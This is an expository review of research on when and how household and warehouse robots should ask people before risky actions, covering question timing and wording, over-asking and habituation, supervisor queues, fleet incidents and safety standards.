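How much control people want depends on the chore. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four versions of one household robot to 21 people, all aged 18 to 34 and 18 of them women. Participants rated how much control they would feel with each version on a five-point scale. A statistical model fitted to the answers gives these ratings:

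| Who controls the robot | Predicted sense of control |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts alone | 2.5 |
| It acts alone on the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Outside involvement reduced the sense of control more than autonomy did. For participants who trusted the hired professional, the last figure rises to 2.6. This matters for home robots that rely on remote operators. More than a third of participants raised security or trust concerns about such operators, such as a stranger seeing their packages and address.

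Participants then ranked the four versions for different chores. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred a robot that acted alone, whether the manufacturer or the user had programmed it. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching prescribed medicine, they overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous version last. Feeding a dog and playing a board game with an ill mother fell in between. Participants most often ranked their own control first for these chores too, but they disagreed about the second choice.

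A possible side effect can move a chore from one group to another partway through. Mopping, for example, is much like watering plants until the robot reaches a wool rug. If the robot asked at that point, the owner would control the one risky decision without having to steer the robot through the rest of the chore. None of the four versions asked questions, though, so the survey shows that people want control over risky decisions but not whether being asked would satisfy them.

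Familiarity may matter as well as risk. In *Towards Natural Language Environment*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had participants play both the people and the robots in a virtual reality household, and found that people wanted robots to consult them about unfamiliar tasks. Almost every task is unfamiliar to a new robot, so an owner might welcome questions in the first week that would be irritating in the tenth.

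### Silence and help in the laboratory

People are dissatisfied when a system guesses what they meant and gets it wrong. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) gave six people vague requests, such as tidying a desk, and had software draw the finished scene. When Google's Gemini 2.0 drew it without asking anything, participants rated their satisfaction with the interaction 1.3 out of 5 and the match with their intention 1.4. When a chatbot first asked what they wanted and passed the details to the same Gemini model, the ratings rose to 3.2 and 3.0.

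The image generator was the same in both cases, so the questions probably explain most of the gain. But six people is a very small sample, and a wrong picture of a desk does no damage. The requests also couldn't be fulfilled properly without more information, whereas an owner who sends a robot back to its charger doesn't expect to be asked anything.

People also seem ready to help a robot in trouble. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), all 38 users helped a robot that failed repeatedly, although one pair gave up at first and helped every time only after the experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. Participants in a laboratory have set time aside and assume the researchers want them to help, whereas an owner at home has no experimenter to send them back to the robot.

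### How often a robot asks

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) varied how often a robot asked questions. Twenty-four people taught simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. In one mode the robot only listened. In the others it asked a question every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited one. The robot learned more in all three asking modes than when it only listened, and people preferred those modes, but none was best in every respect.

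This is evidence against total silence, but it does not show how often a robot doing chores should ask. A teacher has set aside time for a lesson that includes the robot's questions, unlike an owner who is reading the newspaper. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier research, a robot's questions improved its learning but did not significantly reduce teaching time, and that teachers' control over the exchange was important.

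The order of the questions can matter as well as their number. A robot that always asks about whatever it is least certain of may jump between subjects, forcing the person to start thinking afresh each time. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) compared this strategy with one that kept the questions flowing naturally and with a mixture of the two. In a study with 26 people and a small humanoid robot, the mixture was a good compromise between what the robot learned and how hard the people teaching it felt they had to work. A home robot with three questions about the hall and two about the kitchen should therefore ask all the hall questions first, even if its most useful question is about the kitchen.

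Whether a robot seems stupid for asking a question appears to depend more on what it asks than on the fact that it asks. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes experiments in which a robot could ask for a label, for a demonstration or about a specific feature, as in "Should I keep this orientation at the start?" Participants thought the robot smartest when it asked about features. The permission rule produces questions of this kind. "Does it matter if the rug gets wet?" shows the owner that the robot has worked out what could go wrong, which "Is this right?" does not.

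### Saving questions up or asking on the spot

A robot can ask each question as it arises or collect several and ask them together. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in an online study with 20 people. Each participant saw a picture of a piece of furniture and answered three yes-or-no questions from a simulated robot that was looking for it. In one session the robot waited about 165 seconds and then asked all three questions about five seconds apart. In the other it waited about a minute before each question. Participants could do other work while they waited.

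Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred the questions together, and the median answer took 5.3 seconds instead of 6.3. This is weak evidence of a preference, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 per cent of the time if people had no preference. The instructions told participants that incorrect answers were acceptable, so the quicker answers may have been easier or just less careful.

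Hu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They had 18 people tidy objects in a simulated home while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. The study compared three ways of teaching the robot: participants decided for themselves what to teach it, answered its questions after tidying, or answered them while tidying. Overall workload did not differ significantly. Participants found it easier to keep track of what the robot still had to learn when it asked questions, and questions during the task also reduced their need to recall what they had been doing. Some complained of interruptions, but 11 of the 18 ranked questions during the task first.

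The results probably differ because Kwon and colleagues' questions had nothing to do with the other work participants were free to do, while the questions in Hu and colleagues' study concerned the task in hand. An owner who is shaking out the rug can easily say whether the robot may get it wet, but would find the same question a nuisance during a phone call.

A designer can use both findings by separating lasting facts from passing ones. Whether wet wheels may ever cross the rug is a lasting fact, so the robot can ask about it on the day it arrives, along with its other questions about the floors. The warehouse robot can save its questions about unlabelled cartons until a worker comes down the aisle. A question about a leak that starts while the robot is on the floorboards cannot wait. A worker who gets ten questions at once may approve them all after reading two, a possible drawback of batching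 that neither experiment tested.

### Questions that are easy to answer

In another online study of 20 people, Kwon and colleagues compared yes-or-no questions with open ones. Participants saw a picture of an object, such as a cabinet or a bed, and answered questions taken from the records of two simulated robots. They could also answer "don't know" to the yes-or-no questions.

| | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
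|---|---|---|
| Questions per participant | 13 | 27 |
| Median time per answer | 2.7 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Participants who preferred them | 20 | 0 |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough total of 35 seconds for the yes-or-no questions and just over four minutes for the open ones. There were twice as many open questions, but with 13 of each, the totals would still be about 35 seconds and two minutes. The length of the answers doesn't explain the difference, since 89 per cent of the open answers had no more than three words.

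A yes-or-no question is also the easiest to answer without thinking. If the worker doesn't know what is in the carton and the robot offers only "yes" and "no", the worker has to guess or go and look. A "don't know" button makes it easy for the worker to admit not knowing. Kwon and colleagues tested how much this helps a simulated robot. With normal answers, the robot found the right object in 23.7 per cent of searches. When they reversed answers with a probability of 20 per cent, success fell to 17.1 per cent. When they instead replaced answers with "don't know" at the same rate, success fell only to 21.2 per cent, though the robot asked more questions.

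The questions that are easiest to answer do not always give the most accurate results. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, had 1,200 people rank the features of everyday objects by how memorable and useful they were for telling objects apart. Their software then asks about the feature that narrows down the possible objects most, and breaks ties in favour of the one people find easiest. They compared it with two versions of a vision-language model on 120 photographed scenes. Crowdworkers answered one question from each system and ranked the questions by ease.

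| Who chooses the question | Right object found | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with no restrictions | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| The model, limited to one feature | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| The new method | 88.5% | 1.36 |

Limiting the model to one feature made its questions easier but lowered the success rate, because the model sometimes chose a feature that did not separate the objects well, which made the answer less useful.

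In the ranking of features, printed text and colour generally came near the top, while material and size consistently ranked low. But material often determines how bad a side effect is, as with a wool rug or a box of glassware. Participants ranked the features from memory after looking at a picture, and an owner knows a rug much better than that. Even so, "May I get the pale rug in the hall wet?" is probably a better question than "Is the rug wool?", because the owner can identify the rug at once and the robot has said what the harm would be.

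All these studies of wording and spacing look at questions about which object a person means or where it belongs. The person usually knows the answer or can see it in a picture on the screen. To answer a question about the carton, the worker may have to walk over and open it, and rewording the question wouldn't remove that effort.

### How people react to a refusal

A robot that refuses a dangerous order can gain trust. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, rate a robot's responses in ten written scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, each participant saw one randomly chosen response, in which the robot obeyed, refused out of concern for people's safety, or refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly.

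Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused out of concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. Participants judged the alternative safest and the expression of concern most empathetic. But every request was clearly risky, so anyone reading the scenario could see that the robot was right to refuse.

According to Derner, a user study by Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?*, found instead that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. Both results can hold if people judge a refusal by whether they can see the reason for it. They would then see a robot as sensible for refusing to lift an overloaded crate but as broken for refusing to return to its charger.

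A robot with wet wheels may find a rug between it and its charger. If it says only "I can't go to the charger," its owner has to guess why. It could instead say "My wheels are wet, so I'll go along the wall instead of over the rug," which explains the problem and still gets it to the charger. If there is no way around the rug, the robot could offer to wait until its wheels are dry.

Kuzmenko and Shvai tested a robot that could ask questions only in simulation, where formulas partly fitted to participants' ratings stood in for the person. Removing the simulated robot's ability to ask or suggest an alternative raised its rate of harmful obedience from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent of risky commands. This supports giving a robot more options than obeying and refusing, but it does not show whether real people trust a robot more after a question than after a refusal, because no participant rated a robot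 that asked.

### How extra questions could make a robot less safe

So far, the worst that a needless question does is waste time. A more serious objection is that needless questions teach people to approve everything. Psychologists call the underlying process *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. The argument has five premises:

1. A robot that asks more often asks mostly about harmless actions.
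2. People notice that the right answer is nearly always "yes", and check less before they answer.
3. Someone who doesn't check says "yes".
4. The robot treats the "yes" as permission and drops its own doubt.
5. The loss of checking does more damage than the extra questions prevent.

The claim about harmless actions holds whenever a robot's doubts are unrelated to actual danger. Better sensing therefore weakens the argument's starting premise, as it did when the moisture sensor eliminated nine-tenths of the home robot's questions.

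*Let the Agent Do It?* reports blanket approvals, which are some evidence that people check requests less as the requests become familiar, and tend to say "yes" when they don't check. The owner wants the chore done, and "yes" is the quickest way to end the interruption. If careless owners said "no" instead, the robot would take needless detours but leave no marks.

Whether the robot drops its doubt is up to the designer. Suppose that the robot puts the chance of a mark at 40 per cent, and that the owner checks half the time and otherwise says "yes". An owner who checks always answers correctly. After a "yes", the chance of a mark is

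0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25

That is still above the 10 per cent limit for crossing the rug, so the robot should stay off it despite the "yes". An owner might reasonably find this maddening. The robot can avoid the problem by asking a question the owner has to look to answer, such as whether the wheels have left drops on the kitchen floor.

The conclusion depends on the last premise, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that 5 of every 100 crossings would leave a mark. A selective robot asks about 10 crossings, including 4 of those 5, while another robot asks about all 100. As before, an owner who checks stops every harmful crossing the robot asks about, and an owner who doesn't check always says "yes".

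| Share of the selective robot's questions the owner checks | Share of the other robot's questions the owner checks | Marks prevented by the selective robot | Marks prevented by the robot that always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 5% | 1.6 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the owner is less careful with the robot that always asks, but that robot still prevents more marks because it asks about the harmful crossing that the selective robot misses. It becomes less safe only when the owner's rate of checking falls below four-fifths of the rate for the selective robot. Over-asking therefore lowers safety if the loss of attention outweighs the gain in coverage. An owner's annoyance alone does not show that this has happened.

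### What alarms and security warnings can tell designers

Research on alarms suggests that the fall can be very large. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90 per cent of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. The last row of the table applies this pattern to the rug. Four of the selective robot's 10 questions matter, so the owner checks 40 per cent of its questions. Only 5 of the more cautious robot's 100 questions matter, so the owner checks 5 per cent, and that robot prevents less than a sixth as many marks.

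In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to track people's attention to security warnings over five working days. Attention declined during the week but partly recovered between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment on how people responded to permission warnings when installing apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

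Repeated warnings can still work. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland*. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but through 70.2 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The kind of warning and its design evidently make a great difference.

Permission warnings are the closest match to a robot's questions, because a careless click approves the action. Ignoring an alarm is more like not answering the robot, and a well-designed robot would wait for an answer. The figures for alarms may therefore overstate how often an inattentive owner would let a robot cause harm.

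Robot owners might also stay attentive longer than phone users. The harm from a careless app permission may never become visible, whereas an owner who carelessly answers a robot's question sees the stain the same day and has to clean it. Checking the robot's wheel takes only a few seconds. A robot can also describe each situation afresh, which may have some of the benefit of varying a warning's appearance.

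Careful answers are less likely in a warehouse. The worker can't see the glassware inside the carton, checking it takes effort, and it belongs to somebody else. If it breaks, a customer may discover the damage days later, so the worker never connects it with the careless "yes". An owner who answers by phone from the office is in a similar position because they can't see the robot's wheels.

Needless questions will probably make people less careful with robots too. But the size of the effect does not carry over from research on browsers, so a designer cannot use that research to set a safe number of questions per day. The size matters because, as the rug calculation shows, it determines whether extra questions help or harm.

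### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have varied how often a robot asks questions in real homes or warehouses over several weeks and recorded whether people's answers stayed correct. The experiments on timing and wording were much shorter. Half of the participants in each of Kwon and colleagues' studies finished within about seven and a half minutes. Racca and colleagues counted slow and mistaken answers as part of the burden on the people teaching the robot, but only within a teaching session.

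Researchers have measured preferences, speed, workload and trust, but no study appears to have measured how much damage people prevent by answering more questions. It is also unknown whether owners more readily forgive a robot for a stain it caused without asking or for one they carelessly approved.

An experiment could settle the main question by giving two groups of households the same robot but having it ask more often in one group. Researchers would occasionally plant a question to which a careful person would say "no", and make sure that a "yes" had no effect. They would compare the number of wrong approvals in the first week with the number in the eighth.

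Suppose that 90 per cent of people in one group and 70 per cent in the other would still answer a planted question correctly in the eighth week. With one planted question per household, the researchers would need about 60 households in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need the 120 homes for two months, and that is four times as many homes as Figure rented for its housework trial. A warehouse could run a similar test more cheaply by placing unlabelled cartons with known contents in the aisles and counting how often workers look inside before they answer.

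## Who answers, and what happens when nobody does

An owner must be at home and awake to protect the rug by answering carefully. Other people may be able to answer instead, but they differ in what they can see, what they are allowed to approve and how quickly they reply.

| Who answers | What they can see | What they can permit | How quickly they reply | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | The wheels and the rug, or only a picture if they are out | Changes to their own things | In seconds from the same room, in hours if asleep | Low, unless the robot sends pictures to a phone |
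| Bystander, such as a guest | The scene in front of them | Almost nothing | At once, if they stop at all | The robot may film people who never agreed to it |
| Floor worker | The outside of the carton, and the inside if they open it | Whatever their job covers | After walking over | The robot may film colleagues |
| Remote operator | What the cameras show | Whatever the owner has agreed with the company | In seconds if free, longer if other robots are waiting | A stranger sees the home |

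Many questions combine a fact with a decision. A guest can check whether the wheels are wet, but only the owner can decide whether the rug may get wet. The robot could ask the guest to look and contact the owner only if the wheels are wet. The warehouse worker can find out that the carton holds glassware, but may have no right to risk a customer's goods. A robot that follows the permission rule should therefore record whose permission counts for each object.

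### On the floor or behind a screen

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people with different jobs look after twelve robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, puts objects back in place and presses a key when a robot needs help. A remote operator then steers that robot while watching its camera feed in a headset. Good steering takes weeks or months to learn, so the remote operator does nothing else. The floor operator sees each robot only briefly, but learns where the software tends to fail.

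This division would also suit questions about side effects. The person on the floor can lift a carton's lid to check what a camera can't show, and the remote operator can answer without walking to the robot. However, Zhai and colleagues measured how well the robots learned, not whether the two people prevented damage.

The concerns about strangers in the survey by Yang and colleagues suggest that letting a remote operator see inside a home can compromise privacy. A robot could send a picture of only its wheels and the edge of the rug, or describe them in words. That reveals less of the home, but it may leave out the vase beside the rug. When a resident is available, asking them first avoids this trade-off.

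### Predicting who will help

Bystanders often don't respond. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, had 140 people do computer maintenance in a virtual office, where a robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. They led it to the right room after 29.3 per cent of requests, clicked "can't help" after 21.3 per cent and ignored 45.3 per cent. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

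chance of helping = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here h is the person's own helpfulness, which is 0 for the average person. Busyness, b, ranges from 0 (free) to 1 (no time to spare), and ρ is the share of the robot's last five meetings with that person in which it asked for help.

By this formula, the average person helps 49 per cent of the time when free. If they have just enough time to help and still finish their own task (b = 1/7), they help 24 per cent of the time if the robot asked at one of the last five meetings and 11 per cent if it asked at all five. Differences between people have an even larger effect. In the 24 per cent case, someone one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 78 per cent of the time.

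The robot cannot observe h, so it starts with a broad estimate and updates it after each response. In a test with 100 people, Nanavati and colleagues compared this robot with two others, one that ignored differences between people and one that ignored busyness and recent requests.

| Average per session | Full model | Ignores individual differences | Ignores busyness and recent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
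| Requests | 7.76 | 9.64 | 10.40 |
| Times helped | 3.83 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| Times not helped | 3.93 | 6.38 | 6.92 |

The robot with the full model asked for help about 1.2 times less often and still got more of it, though the gain in help was statistically significant only compared with the robot in the last column. The test was online, with one person in the office at a time. Nanavati and colleagues also warn that such a robot could unfairly burden the most helpful people, and women in particular. Side effects raise a further problem, because the person most willing to answer may have no right to decide about the rug.

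In later work, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on records of 134 simulated explorations. It learned to alert its operator mainly when it was unlikely to make progress alone and the operator's help was likely to get it moving. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions while checking pictures of objects it had found. In one session, the robot followed a fixed rule, alerting the operator when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

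| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

After an alert, the robot was exploring effectively again in an average of 11 seconds under the learned rule and 14 under the fixed one, a difference that was not statistically significant. An operator who is already at a screen can therefore respond quickly, even with other work to do. But under the learned rule, help is useful if it increases the area explored, so, like other rules based on task progress, it would not react to the rug. To protect the rug, a designer would have to train the robot on records of damage that people prevented.

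### Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide supervisors among a much larger number of robots. At each time step, the software gives every robot a priority score, and a supervisor who becomes free goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score. The supervisor stays with that robot for a minimum time, to prevent constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

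Their preferred rule ranks robots in this order:

1. robots that cannot continue until a person physically resets them
2. robots that are very uncertain what to do
3. robots that are likely to need a reset soon

At the start of training, the rule leaves the stuck robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time teaching the others.

Hoque and colleagues judge such rules by the *return on human effort*:

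(M/N) · expected value of [total reward / (1 + total human time)]

The reward is 1 for each completed task, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. If a fleet completes the same number of tasks with half the human time, its score roughly doubles.

In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. It also completed more tasks in all three settings (a walking humanoid, a four-legged robot and a hand turning a cube). The supervisors were software and could switch between robots instantly. With four real robot arms and two human supervisors, the rule did only slightly better than the alternatives. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the robot uncertain even when it needs no help.

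The return on human effort does not count side effects. A fleet that crushes a carton on every trip scores as well as one that crushes none if both complete the same tasks, so a warehouse would have to subtract damage from the reward. The priority order also needs to change for robots that have paused to ask, ranking them by how much harm each minute of waiting does and how long the answer takes.

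Suppose robot A is blocking an aisle, at a loss of 6 per minute, and needs three minutes of a supervisor's time. Robot B is waiting beside the carton, at a loss of 3 per minute, and needs one minute. Helping A first loses 3 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 30 in total, and helping B first loses 1 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 27, so the supervisor should start with B even though A's delay loses more per minute.

Researchers have since tried other ways to save supervisors' time. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) presents software that predicts when a robot is about to go wrong and calls a person. The software reduced human intervention in tests with five operators and one type of arm. But one method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers learning across 96 robots, still has a human operator monitor the robots and take over when necessary.

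Larger fleets can also create more work for people. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated a hospital where staff had to intervene an average of 23.8 times with one delivery robot and 64.0 times with six. Under a policy that gave robots more of the deliveries, the averages were 62.0 and 184.8.

### How long a robot waits for an answer

Suppose that a warehouse has 50 robots, each of which asks two questions an hour, and that an answer takes 90 seconds. The 100 questions take 9,000 seconds of work per hour, enough to occupy 2.5 people fully. Three people might therefore seem sufficient, but questions don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and the answer times vary widely around 90 seconds, a standard formula from queueing theory gives these averages:

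| People answering | Share of time they are busy | Robots that have to wait | Average wait before someone starts to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 126 seconds |
| 4 | 63% | 32% | 19 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 13% | 5 seconds |

With three people answering, a small increase in questions makes the wait much longer. If the number rises by 15 per cent, to 115 an hour, the average wait rises to about 11 minutes. At 120 an hour, the three people have no spare time and the queue grows. In practice it would level off, because robots stop working and asking new questions while they wait.

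The wait also depends on how the warehouse assigns the robots' questions to the three people. If each person answers only a third of the robots, the average wait is seven and a half minutes instead of about two, because one person can be idle while another has a queue.

An operator's average workload can be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of single robots that ten of them would keep one operator busy for between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages put no limit on how many robots call at once or how long they wait.

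### When every robot asks at once

The queue formula also assumes that robots' questions are independent of one another. This assumption failed for Waymo's self-driving taxis in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo has a team of people who answer questions from its cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

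Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. On the day of one power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and a surge of requests created a backlog that delayed some replies and added to congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without asking.

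When a warehouse receives a delivery of unlabelled cartons, workers could get the same question from every robot that passes them: whether it can push the cartons. The robots should share answers, so that one worker's reply about a batch applies to the whole fleet. Sharing also spreads mistakes, since one careless "yes" about cartons of glassware would let 50 robots push them.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. A robot that depends on a remote operator may lose contact when it has the most questions, so it needs a plan that works without a connection.

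### Stopping as a hazard

The usual plan is to stop, but Axios points out that hundreds of stopped taxis could block the streets in an earthquake or fire. Some of the stalled taxis in San Francisco also blocked one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which is difficult if the remote staff handle each car separately. A warehouse robot that stops in a narrow aisle could likewise hold up the robots behind it, which might then ask for help too.

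A home robot that pauses while cooking may leave a pan on a hot stove. A robot should therefore make the situation safe before it asks, by turning off the stove or putting down what it is carrying. It should also wait somewhere it will do no harm. If its mop is dripping, the home robot can ask from the kitchen floor it has just mopped, but not from the floorboards in the hall.

The robot also has to decide whether asking is worthwhile if nobody may reply. Suppose that there is an 8 per cent chance that crossing the rug leaves a mark the owner minds. As before, a mark is as bad as 100 extra steps, the detour takes 6 and a question counts as 1. Waiting in vain adds a loss of 2, after which the robot takes the detour. If a is the chance of a reply, and any reply is correct, the expected losses are

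- crossing at once: 0.08 × 100 = 8
- taking the detour at once: 6
- asking: 1 + a · (0.08 × 6) + (1 − a) · (2 + 6) = 9 − 7.52a

Asking is best only if the chance of a reply is above 40 per cent, so at three in the morning the robot should go around without asking. By the formula from the virtual office, the chance would be just above 40 per cent for an average person with free time and below it for a moderately busy one. But that formula is for requests to lead a robot to a room, and answering a question takes less effort.

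After an unanswered question, the robot should do what it would have done with nobody to ask. Here that is the detour.

### Protective stops and pauses to ask

Robot safety standards require several kinds of stop, but none of them is a pause to ask. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. A member of a standards committee describes three of its stops in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. For comparison, the last row of the table adds the pause to ask.

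| Stop | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ending all hazardous functions of the machine |
| Protective stop | Ending the hazardous functions that a protective device guards against |
| Normal stop | Shutting down safely, for example at the end of a shift, without accidentally releasing the load |
| Pause to ask | Holding back a doubtful action until a person replies |

A protective stop might occur when someone steps through a light curtain, a row of beams around the robot. By default, the stop must meet performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A language model's doubt about a rug has no such guarantee, so a designer must not use a pause to ask in place of a protective stop. A person can end a pause to ask by replying "go ahead", but that reply is no reason to restart a machine while someone is still within reach of it.

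A preview of the European edition of the standard (ISO, 2025) also shows a separate clause for an *operational stop*. In European machinery law, this means a stop that leaves the motors powered while the control system checks that the machine stays still. It is the closest match to pausing to ask, because an arm holding a carton needs power to keep hold of it.

For mobile robots, the European Union's new Machinery Regulation comes closer to addressing how a robot asks a person. It replaces the older directive for products that reach the market from 20 January 2027 (CECheck, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*). According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, autonomous mobile machines with a supervisor must send information and alerts to that person, who can stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position. These powers help when a robot is blocking an aisle,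 but they don't settle whether it may push the carton. For machines that lift things, the text published by the European Union (2026) also requires that loads cannot fall unexpectedly if the power fails or the operator stops the machine.

Home robots come under different rules. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes household products and service robots that the public can reach. ISO 13482 covers service robots for personal and commercial use. Its published edition dates from 2014, and ISO lists the revision as a final draft. The summary of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes requirements based on physical contact between people and robots. A robot could meet such requirements and still leave wet tracks on the rugs.

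### Changing the surroundings once

Sometimes it is best to change the robot's surroundings so that it doesn't need to ask. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*. They cite Amazon, which improved its warehouse robots' performance by changing the layout, covering skylights to reduce glare, and redirecting the air conditioning.

Their method starts with the robot showing a person some of its usual routes. The person estimates the side effects and picks the change with the highest net benefit:

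benefit of a change = reduction in the side-effect penalty − cost of the change

The robot then plans again using the altered map. It keeps the change only if it can still do its task within the allowed slack and causes less harm. It repeats this process until the remaining harm is acceptable or no further change is worth making.

In the experiments, removing a rug carried a penalty of 0.4 per unit of area, and covering it with a protective sheet carried a penalty of 0.2. If a rug has an area of 6 units and the penalty for dirtying it is 5, removing it has a net benefit of 2.6 and covering it has a net benefit of 3.8. The sheet also lets the robot keep its usual route.

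Saisubramanian and colleagues tested 24 possible changes in the simulated box-pushing task. After seeing at most five of the robot's routes, the simulated helper could choose a change that prevented the side effects without slowing the robot down. Learning from feedback failed in this test, partly because the robot had no slack for a detour and partly because its description of the situation did not include the rug. Shaping can therefore prevent harm that the robot cannot represent, if a person notices the harm.

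In the warehouse, a worker could open the carton once and label it "fragile" or "safe to push". If that takes three minutes, it saves time once it has prevented more than two 90-second questions. If labels eliminate a fifth of the 100 questions an hour, they also cut the average wait with three people answering from 126 seconds to 40.

These changes can cause new problems. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a permanent change may interfere with later tasks or with other robots. Rolling up the rug, for example, may expose floorboards that water damages more easily. Labels can also go out of date if workers reuse cartons, so whoever packs a carton should relabel it at the same time.
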